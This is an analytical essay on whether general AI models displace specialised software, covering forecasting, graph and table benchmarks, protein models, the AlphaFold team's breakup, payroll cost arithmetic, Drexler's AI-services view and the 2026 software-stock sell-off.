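General language models do worse when the data have a strict structure that is lost when written out as text. Rezaee covers nine kinds of data: tables, networks, time series, images, chemistry, code, databases of linked facts, protein structures, and the point clouds that 3D scanners produce.

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as a shop's daily sales. In 2024 Mingtian Tan and colleagues took three well-known forecasting systems that contained a language model and either removed the model or replaced it with something much simpler. They then compared the altered systems with the originals on thirteen datasets. The altered systems were more accurate in most comparisons, far smaller, and up to a thousand times faster to train and run.

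Two further checks suggest why. When Tan and colleagues replaced the language model's trained values with random ones, the forecasts were just as good, so whatever it had learned from text was not helping. They also shuffled the measurements, and the forecasts barely changed, so the system can't have been making much use of the order of the data.

The language models in the study were already old at the time: GPT-2, from 2019, and the first version of Llama, from early 2023. The study also shows only that a component inside three forecasting systems was unnecessary. It doesn't show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do if the owner gave it the sales figures, the weather forecast and the dates of the school holidays. That model could also read a note saying that the road outside will be closed in June, which a small forecasting program can't do.

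*Intern-S1-Pro* presents a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory with a trillion adjustable values. Although the model is general, its developers added a special module for signals such as heart recordings and animal calls. The module cuts a recording into pieces, whose length depends on how often the instrument took measurements. It analyses patterns within and across the pieces, then passes the result to the language model. It can handle recordings with up to a million measurements.

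The developers compared Intern-S1-Pro on nine tasks with general models that received the signals as text or pictures. The score, called F1, falls when a model misses something or raises a false alarm, and 100 is perfect. On one earth-science task Intern-S1-Pro scored 99.5 and the best of the others scored 72.5. On another task the scores were 65.6 and 64.1. The others were mostly small, cheap models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so larger models might have narrowed the gap. But although Intern-S1-Pro is a general model with a trillion parameters, its developers thought it worth building a specialised part for one kind of data.

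Rezaee found that research teams working on proteins, tables and chemistry, with no authors or institutions in common, each tried representing their data as text or as a plain sequence, then put a specialised component back. Rezaee concludes that specialisation had moved to a different part of the system, not disappeared. This result is important to researchers, but a customer may not care as long as somebody else has built the specialised part.

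### Networks and tables

Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Dev. You can list the three friendships in any order, or give the people numbers instead of names, and the network is still the same. A graph neural network, a specialised model for such data, gives the same answer whatever the order, because it adds up signals from each person's friends and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts. A standard language model reads the list from beginning to end, so the order can affect its answer.

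One way to measure this is to find the largest change in a model's answer when only the order changes:

max |f(x) − f(π(x))|

Here x is the list of friendships, π(x) is the same list in another order, f is the model's answer, and the maximum is over all possible orders. If a model gives a 90 per cent chance that Ana can reach Dev through friends of friends, but 60 per cent when the list is reordered to start with Cara, the measure is at least 0.3. It is 0 for the graph neural network. Only two studies in the literature Rezaee reviewed used anything like this measure, and both used a weaker version.

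In a related 2023 test, Bahare Fatemi and colleagues changed only how the text described a friendship network, for example by using names instead of numbers. The language model's accuracy moved by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the question. This is a failure of robustness, because the facts hadn't changed. In a second study, the group trained a small neural network to turn the friendships directly into inputs for the language model, instead of describing them in text. This raised accuracy by up to 73 percentage points.

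The first study used Google's PaLM models, which came before developers trained models to reason at length. A current model could also write a few lines of code to follow the friendships, and then the wording would hardly matter. Rezaee would call this orchestration, but it would solve the customer's problem. The evidence that general models can't handle networks is quite good for 2023 models that answer directly, but much weaker for 2026 agents.

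When a table contains little data, language models have a clear advantage because they can draw on general knowledge. If a hospital has records of only a few patients with a rare disease, a language model can use what it has read about medicine, whereas a specialised program has only the table. As records accumulate, specialised methods perform better than the language model and need much less computing.

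Larger claims about tables have not held up well. The developers of Tabula-8B, a language model with extra training on tables, reported that it beat specialised methods by 5 to 15 points. Other researchers then trained the same underlying model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, and it reached 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's average accuracy on classification. They also found that Tabula-8B's training data included some of the test data, which could have inflated its accuracy.

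TabPFN, one of the strongest methods for small tables, is hard to classify as general or specialised because it works across subjects but only on one kind of data. It contains no language model and was trained on a huge number of artificial tables. It can predict the missing entries in a new table, whether of patients or of house prices, without further training. A customer who only has tables therefore gets the benefit claimed in premise 5 without needing a general intelligence.

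Some people expect all these gaps to close as general models grow. Rezaee points out that progress by the general model is not enough to show this, and defines the gap at size N as

Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

where L is each model's error. Suppose a general model's error falls from 1.0 to 0.6 when its developers make it ten times larger, and a specialised model's error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The general model has improved a great deal, but the gap is 0.5 both times. Rezaee found no study that had enlarged a language model and a matching specialised model together and measured the gap.

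The closest evidence comes from a study by Johann Brehmer and colleagues, who trained two kinds of network to predict how solid objects move and collide. One kind was built to reflect the fact that the laws of physics are the same whichever way you turn the scene, and it did better at every amount of computing they tried. The other kind needed more data, but it could close that gap if it trained for long enough on rotated copies of the same scenes. Neither was a language model, but the result suggests that extra computing can replace some built-in knowledge, though building the knowledge in can take less computing.

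One person chose all the papers in Rezaee's review, and 40 per cent of them are preprints without a confirmed journal or conference. The coverage is uneven, with 21 references on networks but only one on code. Many of the comparisons did not test whether the general model used the structure of the data. The review is a good reason to doubt claims that language models have already replaced specialised models everywhere, but it doesn't show how the newest models would perform.

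### Weather

Weather forecasting shows how large the difference in computing can be. GraphCast, a specialised model that DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts six hours ahead by predicting 227 numbers, such as the temperature and wind at different heights, for each of about a million points around the world, or about 235 million numbers in total. It repeats this step 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single AI chip.

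A language model that tried to do the same in text would need perhaps three tokens for each number. At a thousand tokens per second, it would take eight days to write out the first six hours of the forecast. A language model can tell you whether to take an umbrella without writing out all these numbers, but it still needs a source for the forecast.

In 2026, weather forecasting still relies on specialised systems. Google DeepMind lists state-of-the-art weather forecasting among the specialist models that agents can use. At Google's developer conference in May, Demis Hassabis said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a time when AI rapidly exceeds human intelligence. According to *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* (2026), the centrepiece of that part of the event was a video about an advance alert from the company's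 weather prediction software.

The specialised models are far ahead in the computational sense, and general models don't match their accuracy. This is a serious exception to premise 6, but a fairly unusual one, because most office work doesn't involve predicting hundreds of millions of numbers at once.

### Proteins and genes

Intern-S1-Pro also provides the most striking victory for a general model. Its developers compared it with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model for biological sequences, on 21 tasks. These are some of the results, on scales where 100 is perfect:

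| Task | Specialised model | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| How brightly a protein glows | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Which reaction an enzyme assists | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| How stable a protein is | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Whether an RNA molecule and a protein interact | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Which family a non-coding RNA belongs to | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

The general model did better on 17 tasks and worse on four. The glowing proteins account for some of its lead, but without them it would still be ahead by about ten points on average.

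Both models trained on the same underlying data, which was only rewritten in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. *Intern-S1-Pro* presents this as a strength of the comparison. It is one for judging quality, because it suggests that a larger model with broad abilities can get more out of the same examples. But it also means that Intern-S1-Pro had task-specific training, so for premise 5, its better results don't show that a general model can do these tasks without anyone preparing it.

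The same publication gives scores for general models without this preparation. On the benchmark built from these biology tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, compared with 52.5 for Intern-S1-Pro. The specialised model averaged 39.24, so it beat the leading general models of late 2025 but lost to Intern-S1-Pro, a general model trained for these tasks.

The result was different where the leading models already had relevant abilities. On questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 and Intern-S1-Pro 63.3. Developers train all their large models to interpret pictures, but not all of them to read long strings of DNA letters.

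The specialised model was in one respect a weak comparison, because it is itself a language model with extra training and is much smaller than Intern-S1-Pro. In 2019, Roshan Rao and colleagues found that a modest network trained on protein sequences could rank proteins by brightness with a correlation of about 0.68, which would be 68 on this kind of scale. The score of 2.57 therefore shows that one specialised model failed, not that specialised methods do badly in general. Against the older network, the general model's lead would be about ten points instead of seventy-five.

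Training on everything at once also had a drawback, because scientific data and ordinary text can interfere with each other. The developers were worried about this, so they gave the two kinds of training data different opening instructions to let the model treat them separately. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that one system may have to specialise internally to do many things well.

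A specialised model is not always better in its field than a general one. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the general model Llama 3.1 with two versions that other groups had trained further, one for physics and one for chemistry. On the test questions, the general version did at least as well in every science, and its advantage was clearest in physics and chemistry. The few questions that only a specialised version got right were spread fairly evenly over all subjects. These models have only 8 billion adjustable values, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for larger or newer models.

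Marjanović and colleagues tested whether a system could combine many models and use the best one for each question. They drew groups from 23 models, including four with scientific training, and selected answers by having a program choose a model in advance, taking a vote, or using another language model as judge. Larger groups nearly always did worse than smaller ones, and most groups did worse than their own best member. Often at least one model in the group had the right answer, but the system couldn't reliably pick it out. A single general model has a practical advantage here, because nobody has to decide which model's answer to use.

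### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, its protein-structure system. We would expect events like this if general systems were replacing specialised ones. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, uses the headline to link the breakup to the company's focus on Gemini, its general model.

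Google DeepMind's own comments support this reading. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give every project a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that the company is now also building Gemini-based systems that can assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. It is also competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on agents.

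The staff's moves are less clear-cut. According to *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), an account of the newspaper's report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, most of the original authors had changed teams within the past year. Some went to projects based on Gemini, others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same owner as DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left altogether. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had worked on AI for programming before he announced his move to Anthropic.

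Jumper's move into programming fits a turn towards general systems, whereas a move from protein structures to enzyme design would have swapped one specialised problem for another.

DeepMind may instead have broken up the AlphaFold team because it had finished its task. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* quotes John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself in 2020. Moult says DeepMind chose the problem because it would be clear whether they had succeeded, and then "they did it". Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group's work helped make AlphaFold possible, would also have stopped: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

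The task was finished only in a narrow sense. Many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. But outside groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold and can continue the work without DeepMind. Scientific American also mentions a commercial reason. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction within Google, because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

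The two readings could both be true, since a company is more likely to move people off a finished project when it has other work for them. Neither involves a general model that predicts protein structures better than AlphaFold. Such a model would be much stronger evidence that one general intelligence could replace specialised programs than any staffing change.

Although the AlphaFold team has gone, Google still connects its general agents to AlphaFold. Its *Gemini for Science* offers scientists agents that can query AlphaFold's database and AlphaGenome, a specialised model for DNA. An agent might manage without AlphaFold, but Google would have less reason to connect the two if Gemini could predict structures equally well by itself.

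General systems can also do work that AlphaFold can't, such as reading the literature and suggesting a drug. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two from the literature, and Co-Scientist, an agent based on a language model, chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the agent has better judgement than Peltz.

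AlphaFold has the further practical advantage of giving a confidence estimate for each part of a predicted structure, so biologists know which parts to check in the laboratory. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on Co-Scientist, wants agents to detect gaps in their own knowledge. A single invented claim can ruin an otherwise good report, and nobody has yet worked out how to give equally dependable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning.

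## Whether a general system replaces programs, uses them or writes them

Google's agents can look up protein structures in AlphaFold, so a general system may serve the customer while a specialised program does part of the work. But Premise 6 requires the general system to displace the program.

A general system can do a task itself each time, call an existing program, or write a new program that then runs without it. Rezaee sorts AI systems similarly, by where the calculation happens. At levels 1 to 4 of the scheme, the language model does the calculation as it processes the text, with help that ranges from a bare description of the task to worked examples. At level 5 it writes code that does the calculation, and at level 6 it chooses and runs a tool or another model. At the last two levels, a separate network processes the data before the language model receives it, or there is no language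 model.

### One payslip

Maria worked 168 hours in March at $20 an hour, including 8 hours of overtime at time and a half. She puts 5 per cent of her pay into her pension and pays 20 per cent tax on whatever is left above $1,000.

| Step | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 160 × $20 | $3,200.00 |
| Overtime | 8 × $30 | $240.00 |
| Pension | 5% of $3,440 | −$172.00 |
| Tax | 20% of ($3,268 − $1,000) | −$453.60 |
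| Maria receives | | $2,814.40 |

If a language model does the payroll itself, it reads Maria's timesheet and the pay rules, calculates her pay and writes the payslip. In April it has to repeat all these steps, including reading the rules.

A general system that uses a payroll program might read an email in which Maria's manager mentions her eight extra hours at the stocktake, and enter 8 in the overtime box. The program then calculates her pay.

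If a general model writes a payroll program, it turns the payroll rules into code once. The program then produces everyone's payslips, and nobody needs the model again until the rules change.

A general system replaces a payroll program only if it calculates the pay itself. If it calls the program, it replaces the clerk who typed in the hours. If it writes a new payroll program, it takes over what Turing called the office work of programming and adds another specialised program.

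### The price of a million payslips

A million payslips is a month's work for a payroll company with many clients. The table assumes that the model reads 1,000 tokens for each employee and writes 500, including its reasoning. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* prices OpenAI's most capable model, released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with half off for large batches that can wait. The other prices come from OpenAI's list. For the ordinary program, the table assumes a millisecond per payslip on a processor rented at 5 cents an hour.

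| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra in a batch | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $100 | $250 | $350 |
| An ordinary program | | | 1.4 cents |

The program is about two million times cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra and 25,000 times cheaper than Luna, the cheapest of the models. These ratios depend on the assumptions. If every request included a 10,000-token rulebook, Astra would cost $80,000 more, or about $4,000 more if OpenAI cached the rulebook between requests. Most of Astra's $28,000 cost is for output, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. Halving the output would save $10,000. No plausible change to the assumptions would bring Astra's cost close to the program's 1.4 cents.

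Having the model write the program is a one-time cost. If GPT-6.2 Astra read 50 million tokens and wrote 2 million while working on the code, that would cost $480. Someone who understands payroll should then check the result, which would cost another $4,000 for two weeks at $50 an hour. Compared with using Astra for every payslip, the program would pay for itself after 160,000 payslips, which is less than a week's worth at a million a month.

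A firm with 20 employees would take more than 600 years to reach 160,000 payslips, so it makes little sense for the firm to write a program. Having Astra do the sums would cost 56 cents a month, compared with the $100 the firm now pays if a payroll company charges $5 per employee. But most of the $100 pays for someone to follow changes in tax law, send the right forms to the tax office and deal with mistakes, so a general system would have to take over those jobs before the firm could cancel its subscription.

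Using both the program and the model is often cheapest for a large employer. If 2 per cent of employees have something unusual on their timesheets, the model could process those 20,000 cases for $560 and the program could handle the rest.

Speed is less of an obstacle than cost. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs five seconds to write one payslip and 58 days to write a million, one after another. A provider can reduce that to under an hour and a half by running a thousand copies at once. The ordinary program would take 17 minutes on a single processor, but either is fast enough for a monthly payroll. TrustList also mentions discounts of 30 per cent for customers who can wait two hours and 40 per cent for those who can wait eight. A five-second delay would rule out the model for a car's brakes or a stock exchange.

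### Errors and identical results

Suppose the model gets 99.9 per cent of a million payslips right. That would be a good rate for a clerk, but 1,000 payslips would still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

The employer could run the model twice and have people check the payslips on which the two runs disagree, but this would miss errors that both runs make. In practice, the errors wouldn't be independent, because a model that misapplies the rule on parental leave in one run is likely to misapply it the same way in the next. If they were independent, the runs would disagree on about 2,000 payslips and both be wrong on only about one.

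An ordinary program makes mistakes too. If its programmer misread the overtime rule, it will underpay everyone who works overtime. That could affect 50,000 people instead of 1,000, but a single complaint may reveal the mistake, and one correction fixes it for everybody.

Payroll also needs the same inputs to give the same results. Two people with the same hours, pay and deductions should receive the same amount, and an auditor who reruns last March's payroll should get last March's figures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can sometimes switch the randomness off, but the answers may still vary because a busy server processes requests in groups of different sizes, which can change the order in which a chip adds numbers.

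The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result because the chip rounds as it goes. If it keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn. But 0.4 + 0.4 + 1,000 comes to 1,001. Such a difference can occasionally change which word a model produces. Providers also withdraw old models, so last March's model might no longer be available to the auditor.

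None of this is an objection to having a model write the payroll program, because the finished program gives the same answer every time, even if the model would write it differently on another day.

### Drexler's services

Some people expect specialised programs to last however capable AI becomes. The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the fullest version of this view before large language models were in wide use. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services rather than a single mind.

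Drexler argues that customers value AI for services such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, none of which needs every ability. To meet new demands, a collection of services only needs a way to add abilities, so it has to include "the service of developing new services". Other services could coordinate the collection and give customers a single place to ask. A customer might not be able to tell the collection from one general intelligence, and Drexler says the "comprehensive" in his "comprehensive AI services" means effectively the same as the "general" in AGI.

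On Drexler's account, developers build broad systems by combining components. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has components for vision, planning, speech recognition and language understanding. Engineers can test each component separately and reuse it elsewhere. They can also have one system check another's work, which is harder when a single system does everything. Drexler wrote mainly about safety, and thought such a collection would be easier to control than a machine that redesigned itself.

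Drexler also separates learning from doing. A manufacturer can collect experience from a fleet of cars, train one improved driving system and send it to all of them. With a thousand cars, it gathers experience a thousand times faster and divides the cost of learning by a thousand for each car. Payroll software already benefits from a simple form of this. If 10,000 firms use the same program and one discovers a mistake in the holiday rules, the other 9,999 get the correction.

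Critics replied that building so many separate systems could be very expensive. Drexler argues that AI will increasingly automate this work, and events since 2019 support him fairly well. A language model that writes a payroll program, for example, is a service that develops services, and the finished program runs without a language model in it.

Drexler's account fits less well in another respect, because the service that makes the specialised programs is much more general than he thought it needed to be. He saw little reward in packing every ability into one system, and expected developers to automate AI research with many loosely connected tools. In 2026 the same model that writes the payroll program can also prove theorems and draft letters. Its developers can train it once and sell it for all those uses, which is a considerable reward. The success of general models doesn't refute Drexler,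 since he did say that general agents could be useful services among others.

### Small models inside agents

Nvidia researchers made a narrower case for specialisation in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They define a small language model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met that definition.

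An agent breaks a job into steps, many of which are the same every time. A payroll agent might read thousands of messages a month just to find the number of hours in each. Developers write long instructions to keep a very broad model to this narrow task. The Nvidia researchers argue that a small model with a little extra training would do it as well, and cost 10 to 30 times less to run than a model ten or more times its size. It would also be easier to train to answer in one fixed format, so the next program can read its output.

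They describe how to make the change:

1. Record the agent's requests to the large model and the answers, apart from its conversations with people.
2. Remove personal information and collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Group the requests to find tasks that keep coming up.
4. Choose a small model for each task and train it on the examples, sometimes by having it imitate the large model.
5. Repeat as the work changes.

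Harder steps still go to the large model. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for tasks such as making safety-critical judgements and drawing conclusions from very long documents.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Its researchers support their case partly with the company's own small models and its software for serving models and for running them on home graphics cards. But Nvidia also sells the data-centre chips that large models need, so it has an interest in large models too. The researchers state that the views are their own.

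They also present the opposing case, that a large model generally understands language better than a small one of the same generation, which might help even with a narrow task. If Maria's manager writes "same as last month, but she covered for Tom on the bank holiday", finding her hours takes more than spotting a number. The researchers answer that agents break work into steps so simple that wider understanding adds little. The two sides disagree mainly about this, since somebody still has to break up the work without losing the fact about the bank holiday.

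The other objection is that a small model's server may sit idle. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per answer as a large one when its server is busy all day. If a firm rents a server for the small model and uses it only 3 per cent of the time, each answer costs about 33 times as much as it would at full use. The large model, which the firm shares with thousands of other customers, is then cheaper. The Nvidia researchers accept that this depends on the case and that the "jury is still out".

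Specialising also needs enough examples. At one message per employee per month, the firm with 20 employees would take over 40 years to collect 10,000 messages.

Since then, prices have weakened part of the argument. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, a larger gap than the Nvidia researchers' 10 to 30 times. OpenAI sells Luna as a ready-made model that customers share, so a customer who wants a cheap model doesn't have to train a specialised one. The case for small models remains good, but a small model doesn't have to be specialised.

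### The cost of joining the parts

Separate programs have to exchange information, which favours a single system that can handle the whole job. If each program in a company had to connect directly to every other, 5 programs would need 10 connections and 10 would need 45.

In many companies, people move information between applications by hand. *Microsoft VP* (Goode, 2026) describes employees copying information from emails into one application after another. It cites research in *Harvard Business Review* which found that employees switch between applications about 1,200 times a day and spend nearly 9 per cent of their working week, or about three and a half hours out of forty, finding their place again.

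Connecting the programs automatically doesn't remove the problem, because they may use the same word differently. In one program "holiday" may mean a day when the office is closed, and in another a day when Maria is away but still paid. If an engineer connects the two without noticing the difference, Maria's pay will be wrong even though both programs work correctly. A general system that reads the staff handbook, the rota and the payslip together could detect an inconsistency.

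Goode, a Microsoft vice-president, expects AI agents to take over the switching while the applications remain underneath, because their lasting value lies in the data, permissions and business rules they hold. Microsoft sells both business software and AI agents, so this conclusion suits its commercial interests, but the payroll example supports it. A system that understands the whole job can use a program for the sums and still keep track of what they are for.

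### Software shares in 2026

Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reports for Reuters that an index of large American software and services companies fell by more than 26 per cent between late January and its lowest point in April. Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply. The sell-off was nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet.

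The index began to recover in late June. From July to September it had its best quarter since spring 2020, and on 6 October it reached its highest level since November 2025, about 5 per cent up on the year. By October, analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Some cybersecurity companies had more than doubled in value because businesses were spending heavily to protect themselves in the age of AI.

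Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, told Reuters that AI had helped many software companies more than it had disrupted them. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs a technology research firm, said the collapse hadn't happened nearly as fast as some on Wall Street expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management was more cautious, and thinks the real test may come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat. Turnquist and Mulberry both work for companies that make money from investing.

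In October, chip shares were still far ahead of software shares, having risen 87.5 per cent since January. By late November, the two had performed about equally over the year, according to هيربرت (2026) in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of a *Financial Times* article.

Share prices are indirect evidence, because they depend on expected profits and not on how many programs people use. A software company could lose most of its value even if all its customers kept using its program. 自由時報's *科技投資人示警：AI吞噬，SaaS黃金時代將終結* (2026) reports an example from Andrew Wilkinson, who buys and invests in software companies. A customer-service department with 30 employees pays for 30 accounts in a program such as Zendesk. If one manager with five AI agents can do the same work, the department may keep Zendesk and cancel 29 accounts. The agents have then replaced the people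 who used the program, and its maker loses 97 per cent of its revenue from that department unless it changes how it charges.

### Clones, rebuilt games and new apps

The fear behind the sell-off was that AI would make software cheap to copy, and this has begun to happen. 自由時報 reports that in October 2026 the programmer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to write seven alternatives to Adobe products, including Photoshop and the video editor Premiere Pro, in about ten days. Thomas later added alternatives to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The Photoshop alternative can open and save layered Photoshop files, but Thomas says it is at an early stage and can't yet replace the original for professionals.

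Matthew Berman, who makes videos about technology, had Claude Fable 5.2 build a browser-based spreadsheet with formulas and pivot tables. The build took about 50 hours and would have cost roughly $11,700 at the model's listed prices. Berman didn't check every function that Excel has. Wilkinson calculates from the build time that AI could produce something like Excel in eight seconds by 2031. The time would have to halve about every four months until then, which is possible, but one spreadsheet is weak evidence for it.

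Hobbyists have also used AI to work backwards from finished video games to source code that people can read and change, which used to take teams of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically compare their version with the original.

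A company replacing its payroll program has the same advantage. It can run the old and new programs side by side for a few months and compare every payslip. Where the payslips differ, someone still has to decide which is right, since the old program may contain mistakes too. An entirely new program has no original to compare with.

Clones therefore add to the number of specialised programs. Developers are also releasing more new phone apps. According to Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 600,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026. The half-year figure was twice that for the first half of 2025. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, links the increase to "vibecoding", in which people describe the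 software they want and let AI write it.

Downloads rose by only 2 per cent over the same period. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* takes this as a sign that hardly anyone wants the new apps. Some may be useful to only a few people, such as an app for one football club's training rota. Such an app was once too expensive to be worth writing. Many more programs never reach a store, because an agent writes them during a task and discards them afterwards.

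There are many more specialised programs than before, although people may not be using more of them. Wilkinson expects the number to keep growing, with much lower profits. He compares programs to aluminium, which was a luxury until people learned to produce it cheaply.

At least one program has disappeared because AI agents took over its job. In June 2026 the software company Notion announced that more than half the users of its email application, Notion Mail, were handling their email through agents, and that some no longer opened their inbox. Notion closed the application in September. The messages still travel through ordinary mail servers, so the agents replaced only the interface people had used to read and sort them.

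### What is hard to replace

Some programs are hard to replace because many people rely on the same record. If two people try to withdraw the last $100 from a joint account at once, the bank's database completes one withdrawal and refuses the other. A very intelligent system with its own copy of the account wouldn't help, because its record of who got the money could differ from the bank's. Payroll similarly depends on the year's running totals, which the employer, the pension fund and the tax office all have to agree on. An AI agent can read or update such a record, and could even write the software that keeps it, but everyone would still have to use the same record.

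Programs are easier to audit when people can inspect their steps. If an auditor asks why Maria received $2,814.40, the employer can show the inputs and the version of the program that used them. A language model could offer an explanation, but, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, the explanation might not describe how the model got the figure. The employer could keep the model's written working and have another program check the sums, but that program could then calculate the payroll itself.

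Regulators ask for something similar when lives are at stake. For the most critical software on an airliner, the usual standard requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground, its wheels are turning and the pilot has pulled the lever. Engineers test the case where all three conditions hold, then make each one false in turn, which takes four tests. A language model has billions of adjustable values and no such list of conditions. But it could write the reverse-thrust code and suggest the four tests, and engineers could put that code through the normal approval process.

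These requirements make it hard for a general system to do the work itself each time, but they are much less of an obstacle to one that writes or uses programs. They also protect some software companies more than others. A company that keeps a record its customers share, or has spent years getting its product approved, still has an advantage if someone clones its software. There is much less protection for companies that mainly sell a convenient interface, as the case of Notion Mail shows.
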